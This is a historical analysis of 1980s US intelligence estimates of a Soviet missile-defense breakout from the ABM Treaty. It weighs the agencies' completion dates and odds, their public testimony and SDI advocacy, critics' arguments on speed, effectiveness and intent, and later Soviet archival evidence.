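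They had also given these dates in 1982, for a program that started that year. If the Soviets had still not started, and the work still took as long, the dates should have been later. The table shows when programs with later starts would have finished, using the 1982 lead time of six to eleven years for 2,000 launchers nationwide.

| Start of the program | Completion at the 1982 lead time | Dates the agencies gave that year |
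|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1988–93 | Late 1980s or early 1990s |
| 1985 | 1991–96 | Late 1980s or early 1990s |
| 1986 | 1992–97 | Late 1980s or early 1990s |
| 1988 | 1994–99 | None in the released summary |

The agencies could keep the old dates because they assumed the Soviets had "already begun making some of the necessary preparations." Each year they kept those dates, they had to assume that more of the work was already done. As of April 1986, the Soviets could have a nationwide defense ready by the end of the decade only if they were already several years into the program or could now build much faster than the agencies had thought in 1982.

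Some of this head start was real. In 1986 the agencies wrote that the factories supplying the new Moscow defenses could also support a widespread deployment, and DIA's director had made a similar argument in 1982. Gazelle, the short-range interceptor for Moscow, was also part of the rapidly deployable system. So the lead time was probably shorter in 1986 than in 1982, but the agencies did not publish a new estimate. A reader who saw only the dates could not tell how much of the work the Soviets had supposedly finished.

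The only ABM system the Soviets were actually building, the rebuilt Moscow defenses, fell behind. In April 1985 the agencies expected it to be complete in about 1987. In April 1986 they expected 1988, and in December 1988 they expected 1989. The system had 100 launchers, a twentieth of the number in the nationwide option. Its delay was a reason to push back the dates for a nationwide defense, although the Soviets might have worked faster in a crash program, and the silos at Moscow were slower to build than aboveground launchers.

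### Why the odds fell

The agencies said in 1986 that they had reexamined their earlier figure. They now thought Soviet leaders probably believed that the long-term harm from the American and allied response would outweigh the near-term military benefits of a breakout. The main harm was that a breakout might unite the United States and its allies behind SDI.

The agencies thought that if the Soviets did decide on a widespread defense, they would more likely wait for a new generation of equipment and begin deploying it in the early to middle 1990s. DIA's director again thought the main text might understate the danger, and he did not think the Soviets needed to wait for new equipment.

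The agencies gave no new observation as the reason for the lower figure, and some of the drop would have happened anyway. Both figures covered the 1980s. About 87 months of the decade remained in October 1982, but only about 44 remained in April 1986. If the risk was the same every month, the chance for the remaining period would be:

**remaining chance = 1 − (1 − original chance)^(44/87)**

An original chance of 10 percent falls to about 5 percent, and 30 percent falls to about 17 percent. The agencies' new figure of 10 percent lies between these two lower values, so it could reflect little more than the passage of time.

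The two figures also covered slightly different events. The 1982 figure included deployment of even a few launchers beyond the treaty limit, while the 1986 figure covered only a widespread deployment beginning in the 1980s, which should be less likely. The 1982 schedules put three years between a decision and the first launchers, so Soviet leaders who had not yet decided in April 1986 had about eight months left to do so if the launchers were to appear before 1990.

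The agencies also became more doubtful about the large radars. In both surveys they wrote that the new network would be technically capable of battle management for a widespread defense. In 1985 they disagreed about whether the Soviets would rely on it, and in 1986 they also disagreed about whether the radars were suitable for the job.

Air Force intelligence also grew more doubtful about the SA-12 air-defense system, and by 1986 believed it had almost no capability against modern long-range warheads. The main text of the estimate still said the system might intercept some types.

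Cost seems to have had little effect on the odds. In the 1985 survey, the agencies expected Soviet spending on strategic forces to grow by 5 to 7 percent a year, or by 7 to 10 percent with a widespread missile defense. Strategic forces made up about a fifth of Soviet defense spending, so the missile defense would have added only about half a percentage point to growth in the whole defense budget. The agencies thought the Soviets might have to slow some other military programs or stretch out the ABM deployment. Army intelligence disagreed, arguing that the Soviets had long made large sacrifices for defense and would do so again if they thought it necessary.

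### What senators heard in 1985

On June 26, 1985, Robert Gates and Lawrence Gershwin of the CIA testified publicly before two Senate subcommittees. The Senate later published the hearing as *Soviet strategic force developments* (1986). According to the newspaper article *'Dramatic' Soviet Weapons Buildup Seen*, Senator Ted Stevens, who chaired the session, responded to Democratic criticism by saying that both parties had asked for a declassified version of briefings from earlier that year.

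The testimony is the most careful public account of the danger from these years. Gershwin (1986) later sent Gates a set of the questions and answers. Senator John Warner had asked about a Washington Times article from the day before, which claimed that the Soviets were likely, according to the secret estimate, to deploy a nationwide mobile defense in 1986. Gershwin replied that the agencies had never judged a near-term deployment likely. He said they thought the Soviets could have a fairly large defense by the early 1990s, "but that is not a prediction."

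He also told Warner that the agencies' understanding of the ABM threat had stayed about the same for several years. He said a lot was going on, but none of it was startling or new.

In written answers to Senator Carl Levin, the witnesses said they had no direct evidence that the Soviets intended to exceed 100 ABM launchers, but did have evidence that the Soviets could do so. They pointed to Krasnoyarsk as an existing violation. They said a nationwide defense would have well over 1,000 launchers, and perhaps a few thousand, but that they had no best estimate.

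They were less forthcoming about the odds. When Senator James McClure asked for their best judgment on whether the Soviets would deploy a nationwide defense in the next five years, they replied that they had made no firm judgment and that analysts had different views. That answer was defensible, since a range of 10 to 30 percent is hardly a firm judgment and DIA had objected to using numbers at all. But the main text of the secret estimates had included that range since 1982, and the senator would have learned from it that most agencies thought a breakout improbable.

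Secrecy does not fully explain the omission, because the witnesses were able to declassify some of the survey's numbers. In another answer to McClure, they released the same growth rates for Soviet military spending that had appeared in the secret survey two months earlier.

Warning time depended on how long the United States would take to detect a deployment. When Senator Dan Quayle asked how long that might be, Gershwin wrote that he could not give an unclassified answer.

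The witnesses were more open about the radars. Their prepared statement used almost the same sentence as the April 1985 survey, including the uncertainty about whether the Soviets would rely on the new network, and omitted only that agencies held different views. When Senator William Proxmire pressed the point, Gates acknowledged that some analysts considered the radars more suitable for battle management than others did.

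Gates believed that the Soviets would use the network if they deployed a widespread defense within the next several years, and that the defense would be much less capable without the network. But he also said there would always be a question about whether a defense was worth having if it depended so much on a few vulnerable facilities.

Gershwin addressed a weakness in data processing that the secret summaries did not discuss. To manage a battle, the radars needed computers that could sort their data quickly and accurately enough for interceptors. He thought the Soviets were technically capable of this but found it hard to tell whether they had done it. His doubt was sensible, since data processing had delayed the Pechora radar for years.

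### The case for SDI

Two days after the hearing, Paul Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to Reagan, gave a speech in Chautauqua, New York, on Soviet strategic defenses. Still speaking of capability, he expressed concern that Soviet activities, taken together, could give Moscow the basis for a nationwide defense.

The language was stronger by October, when the State and Defense Departments released a pamphlet, *Soviet Strategic Defense Programs*, with a preface by Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger. It listed the Krasnoyarsk radar, the rapidly deployable system, possible tests of air-defense radars against missiles, and the newest air-defense missiles. It concluded that these activities together suggested "the USSR may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory."

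The pamphlet gave the early 1990s as the completion date for a defense, slightly later than the range in the secret survey, so it did not exaggerate how soon one might be ready. But it left out the assumption that the Soviets had already begun preparing. It also said the large radars might let the Soviets move "rather quickly" to a nationwide defense, without mentioning any doubt that the Soviets would use them this way.

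Many of the pamphlet's differences from the secret surveys fit its purpose. Its preface describes SDI as a necessary response to Soviet missile-defense work and as a deterrent to a rapid expansion of Soviet missile defenses. An official arguing for a research program needs to show only that a breakout is possible, while an analyst forecasting Soviet behavior has to judge how likely it is.

In a 1985 report to Reagan, Weinberger argued that even a "probable" Soviet territorial defense would force the United States to build more offensive weapons and make them better at penetrating defenses. Such a response would take years, so waiting for proof could leave too little time. This argument supports preparing to some extent for an unlikely event, but how much preparation is justified depends on the odds, which the administration did not make public.

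The pamphlet attracted little attention. On October 16, 1986, Gershwin (1986), in *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, told CIA director William Casey and his deputy, Gates, that it had landed "with a dull thud" and that the government's effort to publicize Soviet defenses had been "a general failure." They had asked him what more they could release, and he answered that plenty of good material was already public but the administration was hardly using it. In a speech defending SDI three days earlier, Reagan had cited little more than the Krasnoyarsk radar.

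He suggested a televised presidential address with charts and aerial photographs, a new pamphlet, or another public appearance before Congress by himself and Gates. He thought the Pentagon alone lacked the credibility to make a new pamphlet succeed. But the Senate testimony had received considerable attention, and he knew of no challenge to its credibility.

Gershwin also saw a risk that critics would accuse the two men of politicizing intelligence by releasing it selectively, though he thought the accusation would be unjustified. He warned that some policy officials would use a new pamphlet to force out secrets that the government ought to keep. Yet he advised that a draft about Soviet acquisition of Western technology needed "a tougher tone" before release.

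In the memorandum, an intelligence officer advises on how to persuade the public and treats the selection and tone of the evidence as part of that job. The memorandum does not show anyone changing an intelligence judgment to help SDI. Six months earlier, the agencies had lowered their estimate of the odds of a breakout, which did not make the Soviet threat look worse.

### Gates in San Francisco

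On November 4, Gershwin sent Gates more unclassified material, including the answers from the 1985 hearing. On November 25, in *The Soviets and SDI*, Gates (1986) described the Soviet program to the World Affairs Council of Northern California. He said he hoped the audience's main question afterward would be why the United States had waited so long to build a defense.

Gates had some new evidence. The United States had counted six of the new large radars in 1985. He now counted nine, including three detected in 1986, and expected one or two more. He said they covered almost every approach to the Soviet Union and might let the Soviets build a nationwide defense rather quickly. He estimated that they could defend key targets on both sides of the Urals by the early 1990s. He then repeated, almost word for word, the pamphlet's warning that the USSR might be preparing a nationwide defense.

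Other parts of Gates's speech closely match the April 1986 survey, including the passages on the Moscow production lines and the components of the rapidly deployable system. He left out the judgment in the survey's next paragraph that a widespread deployment was unlikely. He also left out the disagreement about the radars and the Air Force's doubts about the SA-12.

A 10 percent chance does not contradict Gates's words "may be preparing." He also said that the Soviets were creating an option and acknowledged that the resulting defense would have deficiencies. The percentage was secret, so he could not have cited it. But he could have repeated, without revealing anything secret, what Gershwin had told the Senate in open session, that the agencies had never called a near-term deployment likely. That answer was in the packet on its way to Gates three weeks before the speech.

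The agencies may have discovered some of the three new radars after the April survey, but they knew about all three when they wrote the next available survey in the series, in 1988. They still considered a widespread deployment unlikely. Additional early-warning radars were not by themselves evidence that the Soviet Union had ordered more interceptors.

Gates said in the speech that the Soviets had spent nearly $150 billion on strategic defense over ten years, almost 15 times as much as the United States, and the Los Angeles Times put the comparison in its headline, *Soviets Held Outspending U.S. on Strategic Defense*. In his account, strategic defense also included a system against bombers and cruise missiles, with nearly 12,000 launchers and 10,000 radars, and bunkers for more than 175,000 officials, so the total indicates little about how much the Soviets were spending to stop ballistic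 missiles. Gates himself called such estimates "not particularly reliable" in absolute terms, though he thought they were useful for comparison.

The Congressional Record printed the speech the following spring, on April 8, according to its index entry *Gates, Robert M* (1987).

### The warnings outlast the estimates

In December 1988, the agencies wrote in CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* that the Soviets had developed every component they would need for a widespread defense, all of which had still been in development in 1986. Yet the agencies thought a deployment was unlikely through at least the mid-1990s. They expected less danger even though Soviet capability had grown, so a list of finished components was a poor guide to whether a breakout was coming.

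The agencies gave no percentage this time, and the released summary contains no dissent about the likelihood of a deployment, though DIA may have disagreed in the longer volumes. The summary also does not mention the large radars, which had been central to the earlier surveys.

As part of the new judgment, the agencies saw signs that the Soviets might be developing a new ABM system, which could be ready in the late 1990s to defend Moscow or possibly a wider area. In 1986 they had expected any new generation to begin appearing in the early to middle 1990s, so the new system, like the work at Moscow, seemed to be running late.

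Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms are a less likely explanation. The agencies thought they might eventually lead to a less threatening Soviet force, but had not yet seen any change in the basic elements of Soviet defense policy and preferred to wait and see. They considered a breakout unlikely even though the Soviet Union was still investing about as much in defensive weapons as in offensive ones.

Some people outside the government still saw the radars as proof of a breakout. On December 23, Evans and Novak (1988) reported in *Bush's Headache* that satellites had found what appeared to be two more large radars under construction, which would bring the total to eleven. They treated the discovery as a sign that Gorbachev had approved a nationwide missile defense in exchange for the army's support, but offered no evidence of new interceptor sites. They also wrote that the United States had no phased-array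 radars, when in fact it had several, including the new one at Thule.

Some senior officers were more skeptical. In 1989 General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to abandon the treaty, in part because of the cost of competing with the American response. The agencies had given a similar reason in 1986, but had put more weight on the response than on the cost.

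In a February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the Bush administration again said that Soviet activities, taken together, suggested the USSR might be preparing a territorial defense. By then the Soviets had promised to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, destroyed the radar parts at Gomel, and offered to stop operating air-defense radars during ABM tests. The administration conceded that these steps "could affect" its judgment, but it did not withdraw the warning.

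The remaining evidence included the rebuilt Moscow defenses and the eight large radars on the border, which the administration acknowledged were apparently legal. The administration described the radars as a possible "long-lead-time component" of a nationwide defense and noted that the Soviets had the world's only active production line for ABM interceptors. These points were reasonable evidence of how quickly the Soviets could build such a defense, but much weaker evidence that they had decided to build one.

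Unlike the secret surveys, the compliance reports could raise a legal concern about Soviet preparations without predicting that Moscow would complete a territorial defense, because the treaty banned even a "base" for one. But under the 1985 American interpretation, a charge that the Soviets were preparing such a base required a breach of one of the treaty's more specific articles. Radars and a Moscow defense that the treaty permitted could not support that charge, and the Soviets were dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar, the violation that had supported it best.

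## Were the breakout estimates exaggerated?

The official completion dates were probably several years too early, but the estimated odds of a breakout are harder to fault. The Soviets took about 14 years to finish 100 new launchers around Moscow. The Soviet documents that historians have seen since the Cold War contain plans for wider defenses but no decision to deploy them. The worst exaggerations came from outside the government. In 1989 a Heritage Foundation analyst wrote that the Soviets would need only about two years to build a nationwide defense. US intelligence agencies had estimated six to eleven years in 1982.

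Critics of the official warnings made three kinds of claim, and a good case for one of them does little for the others.

- "Could not be built fast" challenges the completion dates.
- "Would not work" challenges the idea that a Soviet defense would weaken American deterrence. Crews can finish a defense on time and it can still fail.
- "Would not be chosen" challenges the odds of a breakout. A government can be able to build something quickly and never want it.

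### Could the Soviets have built it quickly?

Critics most often pointed to the slow pace of work at Moscow. The Soviets began modernizing the city's defenses in 1978 and were only just finishing in 1990, by American accounts, although they had only 100 launchers to install. It seemed unlikely that the same industry could install 2,000 in less time.

The work took even longer than the critics knew. Podvig (2013) traced it through the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who had privately admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. Builders finished the Pushkino radar in October 1987, but the military insisted it needed more work. The system entered experimental service in December 1989, and the interceptors were installed between 1990 and 1992.

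Moscow was arguably a poor model for a breakout. The 14 years include time spent developing equipment that a nationwide program could have reused. Most launchers in a nationwide defense would have stood above ground, where they are quicker to install than in silos, and crews could have worked on many sites at once. At the Moscow rate of about seven launchers a year, building 2,000 would have taken about 280 years, which is implausible. The Moscow system also did not remain a high priority. Podvig found that work slowed from 1987, when new studies gave such systems a smaller role and a coming treaty was expected to remove the American missiles in Europe that they were supposed to stop.

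Even so, the delays show how poorly the agencies could predict Soviet progress. In April 1985 they expected the Moscow system to be complete in about two years, and it took seven. If a nationwide program that started in 1982 had slipped by the same five years, it would have finished between 1993 and 1998 instead of between 1988 and 1993. The delay might have been shorter for a program that Soviet leaders badly wanted, since some of the delay at Moscow was political. But a nationwide system would also have created many more opportunities for engineering mistakes.

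The early part of the agencies' schedules looks especially doubtful. In every 1982 schedule, the first extra launchers would have appeared about two years before the developers began flight-testing interceptors at the prototype of the new Moscow system in March 1987. A Soviet government in a hurry might have deployed first and fixed the faults later, which Podvig describes as fairly common Soviet practice. The launchers might then have appeared by the agencies' dates but been of little use.

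There is also some doubt about the rapidly deployable system, which was supposed to supply most of the launchers. Katayev's papers do not use that American name, but they describe a short-range interceptor project called S-225, which dated from the early 1960s. The Soviets ended it in the early 1980s and incorporated what was left into the Moscow system. S-225 was probably the program the Americans were watching, because they believed the rapidly deployable system and the new Moscow defenses shared an interceptor. If so, the Soviets were closing the program at about the time the agencies based their schedules on it. A successor, S-550, was not due to be ready for deployment until 1992.

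American analysts had overestimated Soviet missile defenses before. In the 1960s they initially predicted thousands of launchers for Galosh, the large interceptor the Soviets were installing around Moscow. In a national estimate released by the CIA (1965), intelligence agencies wrote that by 1975 the Soviets could defend 20 to 30 areas containing a quarter of the population and more than half of Soviet industry. The Soviets planned eight complexes around Moscow with 16 launchers each, but they slowed the work in 1968 and completed four. In 1975 they had 64 launchers, all defending the Moscow area.

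The analysts had written "could", and had said they were unable to estimate the scale or timing with confidence. The ABM Treaty also capped Soviet deployments from 1972, but the slowdown came four years before that. The agencies had also written that they believed the Soviets *would* defend their major urban and industrial areas, and this prediction about a Soviet choice was wrong. The Galosh forecast is therefore better evidence against American judgments of Soviet intentions than against American estimates of construction speed. It also counts less against the 1982 estimate, in which the agencies gave a deployment odds of 10 to 30 percent instead of predicting that it would happen.

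Critics also questioned whether the Soviets had the equipment for a breakout. In 1988 a Defense Department spokesman said there was no evidence that the Soviets were mass-producing ABM radars or making more interceptors than the Moscow system needed. No one had seen the Soviets test their transportable radars together with the new large ones, which they would have had to do before relying on the combination in a war.

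Holmes (1986), in *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars*, raised the possibility that the Soviets had secretly made large numbers of interceptors and radars and hidden them in warehouses. In that case, he wrote, they could begin deployment immediately and might gain a lead of as much as five years over the United States. He gave no evidence that such a stock existed.

Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, presented the stockpile as fact. He wrote that factories at Tyumen and Gomel might eventually make close to 3,000 interceptors, that the Soviets were building hundreds of underground sites to house them, and that at least six of the large radars had exchanged data as a network. If all this was true, the Soviets had already done most of the work needed for a breakout.

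Fisher's sources were mainly articles by the defense reporter Peter Samuel and reports in the Washington Times, all from March and April 1988. General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that year that press reports of a breakout already under way were "erroneous". Fisher also wrote that ten of twelve Pechora-type radars were operating. A year earlier, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci had counted nine new large radars outside Moscow, only three of them working. The two-year estimate depended on nearly finished radars and stored interceptors, so it would be weak if neither existed.

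The Pentagon's own SDI office gave a much longer estimate in 1988. It thought that even if the treaty ended immediately, the Soviets would need until after 2000 to build a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors. That is at least 12 years, longer than the slowest 1982 schedule for 2,000 launchers. The office may have been thinking of a larger or more advanced defense, but it gave this estimate even though it had good reason to make Soviet defenses sound close.

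### Would it have worked?

Even if the Soviets had met the agencies' dates, critics doubted that the resulting defense would protect much. Their simplest argument was that the large radars were few and vulnerable. In 1984 four prominent opponents of SDI, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, described Krasnoyarsk as "a single highly vulnerable radar installation" of only marginal importance to a large-scale breakout. John Pike and Jonathan Rich similarly noted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) that the dispute concerned one radar and not a whole new ABM system.

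This argument was strong for Krasnoyarsk but weaker for the other eight large radars, which were legal and would remain after Krasnoyarsk was gone. For these, the critics argued that nobody could harden such huge buildings against a nearby nuclear explosion. DIA had already answered in 1982 that an attacker might not reach the radars in time, so their fragility made the defense unreliable but not worthless.

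The other technical argument was about penetration aids. In 1987 Lawrence Woodruff, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told the House Armed Services Committee that the Soviets had spent more than ten years and billions of dollars on their Moscow defenses. The United States believed it could get through them for much less, with a small number of Minuteman missiles carrying "highly effective chaff and decoys". If the Soviets built a larger or better defense, he said, newer aids were available.

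Penetration aids exploit different weaknesses in a defense:

- Light decoys work in space, where there is no air to slow them down, so an empty balloon travels alongside a warhead at the same speed. Engineers can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the real target looks like a decoy. The physicist Richard Garwin compared this to dressing a king as a beggar, which is cheaper than dressing a hundred beggars as kings.
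- Chaff can fill a large volume of space and hide whatever is inside it, or form many small clumps, any of which might contain a warhead.
- Jammers drown out the radar's echo with a signal of their own.
- Maneuvering warheads turn in the atmosphere, so that an interceptor heading for the predicted meeting point misses.

A jammer has a built-in advantage. A radar signal spreads out on the way to the warhead and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. A jamming signal makes the trip only once and weakens with the square. If the jammer travels close to the warhead:

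**jamming strength ÷ echo strength ∝ distance²**

The jamming is therefore nine times as strong relative to the echo at 300 kilometers as at 100 kilometers. The radar works better as the warhead approaches, but by then the defenders have little time left.

Decoys work mainly by using up interceptors. Suppose 500 American warheads survive a Soviet first strike, and the Soviets have 2,000 interceptors that never miss and can all reach the attack. Without decoys, the defense could stop every warhead. Now suppose each warhead travels with nine decoys that look the same as it on Soviet radar. There are then 5,000 objects, and the interceptors can hit 2,000 of them, or 40 percent. On average, the defense stops 200 warheads and 300 get through.

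Supporters of the official warnings had two reasonable replies. The first was that a defense with fast short-range interceptors can wait until the atmosphere has stripped away balloons and chaff. A decoy that still works in the atmosphere has to be heavier or carry its own small rocket, and at some point designers would do better to add another warhead instead. But a short-range interceptor protects only a small area, and the attacker can send more warheads there than the site can stop.

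The second reply was that the American response would take time. The United States had tested maneuvering warheads and many types of decoy, but it would still need time to fit them to missiles. By 1988 the Pentagon had dropped a plan to put penetration aids on Minuteman. The 1991 budget request included about $100 million for the main research program, two percent of the request for SDI. Critics took the small budget as a sign that officials weren't very worried about a breakout. That is plausible, but the small budget also meant that the United States would take longer to respond if a breakout did occur.

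Holmes argued that Soviet planners needed only a defense that could cope with the American missiles left after a Soviet first strike, not a perfect one. The agencies had held a similar view in 1982. The argument is weaker for missiles on submarines, which a first strike could not easily destroy. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,000 American warheads on submarines. Even if only half were at sea, they would outnumber the 2,000 interceptors without any decoys.

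The Soviet military seems to have reached a similar view. According to Podvig, the optimism of 1985 gave way in 1987 to estimates that systems like Moscow's could play only a much more limited role. As part of the same studies, the military wrote technically unrealistic specifications for missile defenses. American critics were therefore probably right that the defense would have worked badly. That matters for judging how dangerous a breakout would have been and how attractive it looked in Moscow, but it doesn't show that construction would have been slow.

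### Would Soviet leaders have chosen it?

By 1990 the cost of a nationwide defense looked like a decisive objection to the breakout estimates. Critics thought it would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, when the Soviet economy was in serious trouble and the government was moving money out of the military. The Soviets would also have had to pay for the arms race that followed.

This argument is much stronger for 1990 than for 1982, when Soviet military spending was still growing and the agencies did not expect cost to stop a determined leadership. Past spending is better evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1987 the CIA told Congress that only $6 billion, or 4 percent, of an estimated $150 billion in Soviet strategic defense spending over ten years had gone to ABM activities. Neither figure includes research and development, which was a large part of the ABM effort.

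The agencies had written in 1982 that the treaty served the Soviets well, and even its American opponents agreed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), in a paper skeptical that missile defenses drive arms races, quoted an analyst who said the treaty had spared the Soviets an expensive competition in an area where the United States was ahead. Holmes gave much the same reasons for why the Soviets signed it in 1972. If the treaty benefited Moscow this much, Moscow had good reason to stay in it.

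Treaty opponents replied that the Soviets had signed to gain time and would leave once they caught up. On that view, the odds of their leaving depended on technology, and the Soviets were not catching up very fast. Pike and Rich judged in 1984 that Soviet ABM technology was comparable to American technology of more than a decade earlier. The United States had given up on its own system of that generation in the 1970s because it did not seem worth the money against Soviet missiles. The Soviets would now have faced a larger American threat with similar equipment.

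Pike and Rich also saw no sign of the other work that would accompany a breakout, such as more radars suited to battle management. They concluded that the radar that did exist would guide anti-satellite weapons, because they thought it was too far inland for early warning and that building in the Arctic instead would not have been a serious obstacle. Later evidence suggests that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviets chose the inland site to save money on construction. Pike and Rich's mistake about its function didn't affect their main argument, because under either explanation the radar was not the start of a nationwide defense.

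Critics of the breakout estimates also relied on Soviet capability when they defended the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists warned that if the treaty collapsed, American submarine missiles could become "theoretically vulnerable" to a Soviet defense made from new radars and existing air-defense missiles. This warning is compatible with doubts about breakout if it was the treaty that kept the Soviets from building and testing such a defense. But anyone who held both views had to accept that the Soviets had enough capability to make a treaty necessary.

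Stephen Meyer, a specialist on the Soviet military at MIT, claimed more narrowly that there was no evidence of an organized Soviet program, like the one in the United States, to devise an integrated defense for deployment at the earliest possible date. The Soviet documents partly contradict him. On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large collections of projects, one for ground-based missile defenses and one for space weapons. Many of the projects already existed, and the defense industry used SDI to seek more money for them. But Meyer was right that the Soviet Union was not rushing to deploy a defense. The stated aim was to create a technical base by 1995 in case a multilayered defense proved necessary, and the decision included no commitment to deploy anything.

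### Did the Soviets already have a nationwide defense?

William Lee, a retired DIA officer who had worked on Soviet military production, thought the official estimates understated Soviet missile defenses. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with William Lee* (1996), he argued that the Soviets had long ago built a nationwide missile defense disguised as air defense. If he was right, the breakout had already happened and the warning time was zero.

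In Lee's account, recorded by the National Security Archive, the Soviets reviewed their missile defenses around 1967 and found that the Moscow system was a dead end. They also realized that the CIA had mistaken the SA-5, which he called a dual-purpose weapon, for only an anti-aircraft missile. So they negotiated a treaty to stop the American program while they deployed the SA-5 across the country, followed by the SA-10 and the new large radars. He thought the deception worked because the Americans had already misled themselves about Soviet defenses.

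There was some evidence for this. The SA-5 was developed at Sary Shagan, the main Soviet test center for missile defense. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, the Soviets deployed it at more than 100 locations, each with 18 to 30 launchers. That makes at least 1,800 launchers, about as many as in the nationwide ABM system the agencies imagined in 1982. The Heritage Foundation claimed that the Soviets had repeatedly tested air-defense missiles at altitudes above 100,000 feet, higher than any bomber flew. By his own account, Lee had also been right before. In 1966 he and his colleagues warned McNamara that the Soviets would put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviets began flight-testing such missiles in 1973.

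The CIA had considered the SA-5 carefully, though. American satellites first photographed the launch sites in July 1964, near Tallinn in Estonia, and analysts called the weapon the Tallinn system. With no missiles or radars in the pictures, the agencies at first thought it probably was a missile defense. By 1967 CIA analysts had changed their minds, for four main reasons:

- The radars looked like improved versions of older air-defense radars and seemed unable to handle ballistic missiles.
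- The missile had wings, which are useful for turning in the atmosphere after an aircraft. Analysts had missed them in an earlier photograph because of a shadow.
- No site had facilities for nuclear warheads, which the analysts thought an interceptor of that period would need to destroy a warhead.
- The sites formed a barrier like that of the older SA-2 air-defense missile, with gaps too wide for a short-range missile defense.

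Manteuffel reports that other agencies disagreed. Air Force intelligence thought the system probably could defend large areas against missiles, even without the large radars. Army intelligence thought the sites with proper radar support could intercept missiles. DIA, where Lee later worked, could not rule out a local missile-defense role but considered it unlikely on balance.

None of the CIA's reasons was conclusive alone. The weakest was the absence of nuclear storage, which satellites could have overlooked or the Soviets could have added later. The testing record is stronger evidence. Soviet commanders would have wanted tests against targets like American long-range warheads before relying on the SA-5 or its successors in a nuclear war. Fisher cited press reports of some 100 air-defense tests against missile warheads, but the fastest missile that the SA-10 or SA-12 had reportedly been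 tested against was the SS-12, which had less than a quarter of the range of the American Poseidon and about half its maximum speed.

Soviet planning documents also fit badly with Lee's account. In 1978 the government approved a future system, A-1035, to defend the country's main administrative centers and military sites. In 1985 it asked for only a preliminary design by 1988. Soviet leaders would have had less reason to start designing such a system if the SA-5 already provided this defense. Lee could have replied that they wanted a better one, but his own history of the Moscow defenses makes rapid Soviet progress hard to believe. He said that after 1967 the Soviets set out to copy an American design there "as fast as they could" and took 22 years to do it.

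Lee was probably wrong, but the Tallinn system did change American forces. Manteuffel describes its discovery as a major reason the Pentagon decided in November 1964 to put several warheads on each missile, since extra warheads were the surest way to exhaust a large defense. The United States responded on a huge scale to a missile defense that probably did not exist. Critics who said a Soviet defense wouldn't work were right to distinguish its real performance from American fears, but those fears could drive an arms race even if the defense didn't work.

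### What Soviet sources added

In 1988 Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who arranged the visit to Krasnoyarsk, described several missile-defense proposals that the Soviet Union had dropped. Work on ground-based beam weapons began in the late 1960s and ended because the technical problems were too severe. A debate in the early 1970s about weapons in space ended the same way. Later the missile designer Vladimir Chelomey took a plan for space-based interceptors directly to Leonid Brezhnev, but a commission rejected it after a heated argument. Velikhov said the plan would have brought "fantastic expenditures" without increasing security.

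Velikhov was campaigning against SDI at the time, so it suited him to tell Americans that his own country had considered the idea and rejected it. His examples also involved beams and space weapons, not the ground-based radars and interceptors in the American estimates. The examples are still evidence that Soviet leaders could reject an influential designer's ambitious missile defense proposal, which makes it less convincing that they were bent on any available defense.

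Katayev's papers are better evidence because he and his colleagues did not write them for the public. They support each side on some points. Officials who warned of a nationwide defense were right that Soviet institutions wanted one, or at least wanted to design one. A-1035 existed on paper four years before the 1982 estimate. The S-550 was to be mobile or at least relocatable, and under the 1985 plan it would defend "objects of special importance." Another project, expected to be deployed by 1991, would have protected missile silos with short-range interceptors.

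The papers support the critics on timing. In 1985, US agencies wrote that significant defenses could be in place by the late 1980s or early 1990s, but the Soviet plan at that time called for early design work on the system that most resembled a nationwide defense. If Soviet leaders had decided in 1982 to deploy as fast as possible, they would have had to rely on the Moscow equipment, which was behind schedule, or on the S-225, whose development was ending.

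According to Podvig, Soviet political leaders were not confident that they could control their own defense industry, which kept proposing new systems and paid little attention to whether these might upset the nuclear balance. He thinks they opposed SDI partly to hold back the Soviet program. If so, a breakout might have started with designers and ministries pushing a deployment that the leaders found hard to refuse. American analysts who studied only what Soviet leaders wanted could have underestimated this risk.

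These papers are the copies and notes of one official who worked on the defense industry, so a secret military plan could be missing from them. Memoirs are of limited help because Soviet participants contradict each other.

Evidence from related Soviet programs suggests that American analysts tended to overrate equipment they could see only from outside. The Pentagon had described a laser at Sary Shagan as probably able to attack satellites. In July 1989 American visitors found a 20-kilowatt laser there, a hundredth as powerful as the largest American weapon laser. Intelligence officials confirmed that this facility had worried them most, partly because of its large mirror system for aiming the beam.

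American intelligence agencies also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet offensive missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compares their estimates with Soviet flight-test results. The agencies had judged that the missiles introduced in the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets, but Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 meters. The agencies credited the Soviet Union with an ability to destroy American missile silos that it barely reached in 1991, about ten years later. This doesn't prove that they also exaggerated Soviet missile defense, but it makes an overestimate more believable than an underestimate.

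### Why the absence of a breakout settles little

The estimated completion dates were conditional, so the fact that the Soviet Union never broke out of the treaty does not show that they were wrong. The agencies said that if the Soviets decided in 1982 to build 2,000 launchers, they could finish six to eleven years later. The Soviets made no such decision, so nobody found out how long it would have taken. The agencies also judged that the Soviets would almost certainly deploy a widespread defense if the United States withdrew from the treaty first. This was not tested either, because the Soviet Union no longer existed when the United States withdrew in 2002.

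The Soviets might also have been fully capable of building a defense but held back because of the treaty and the threat of an American response. The delays at Moscow, the late testing and the design schedules are therefore much better evidence of Soviet capability than the absence of a breakout.

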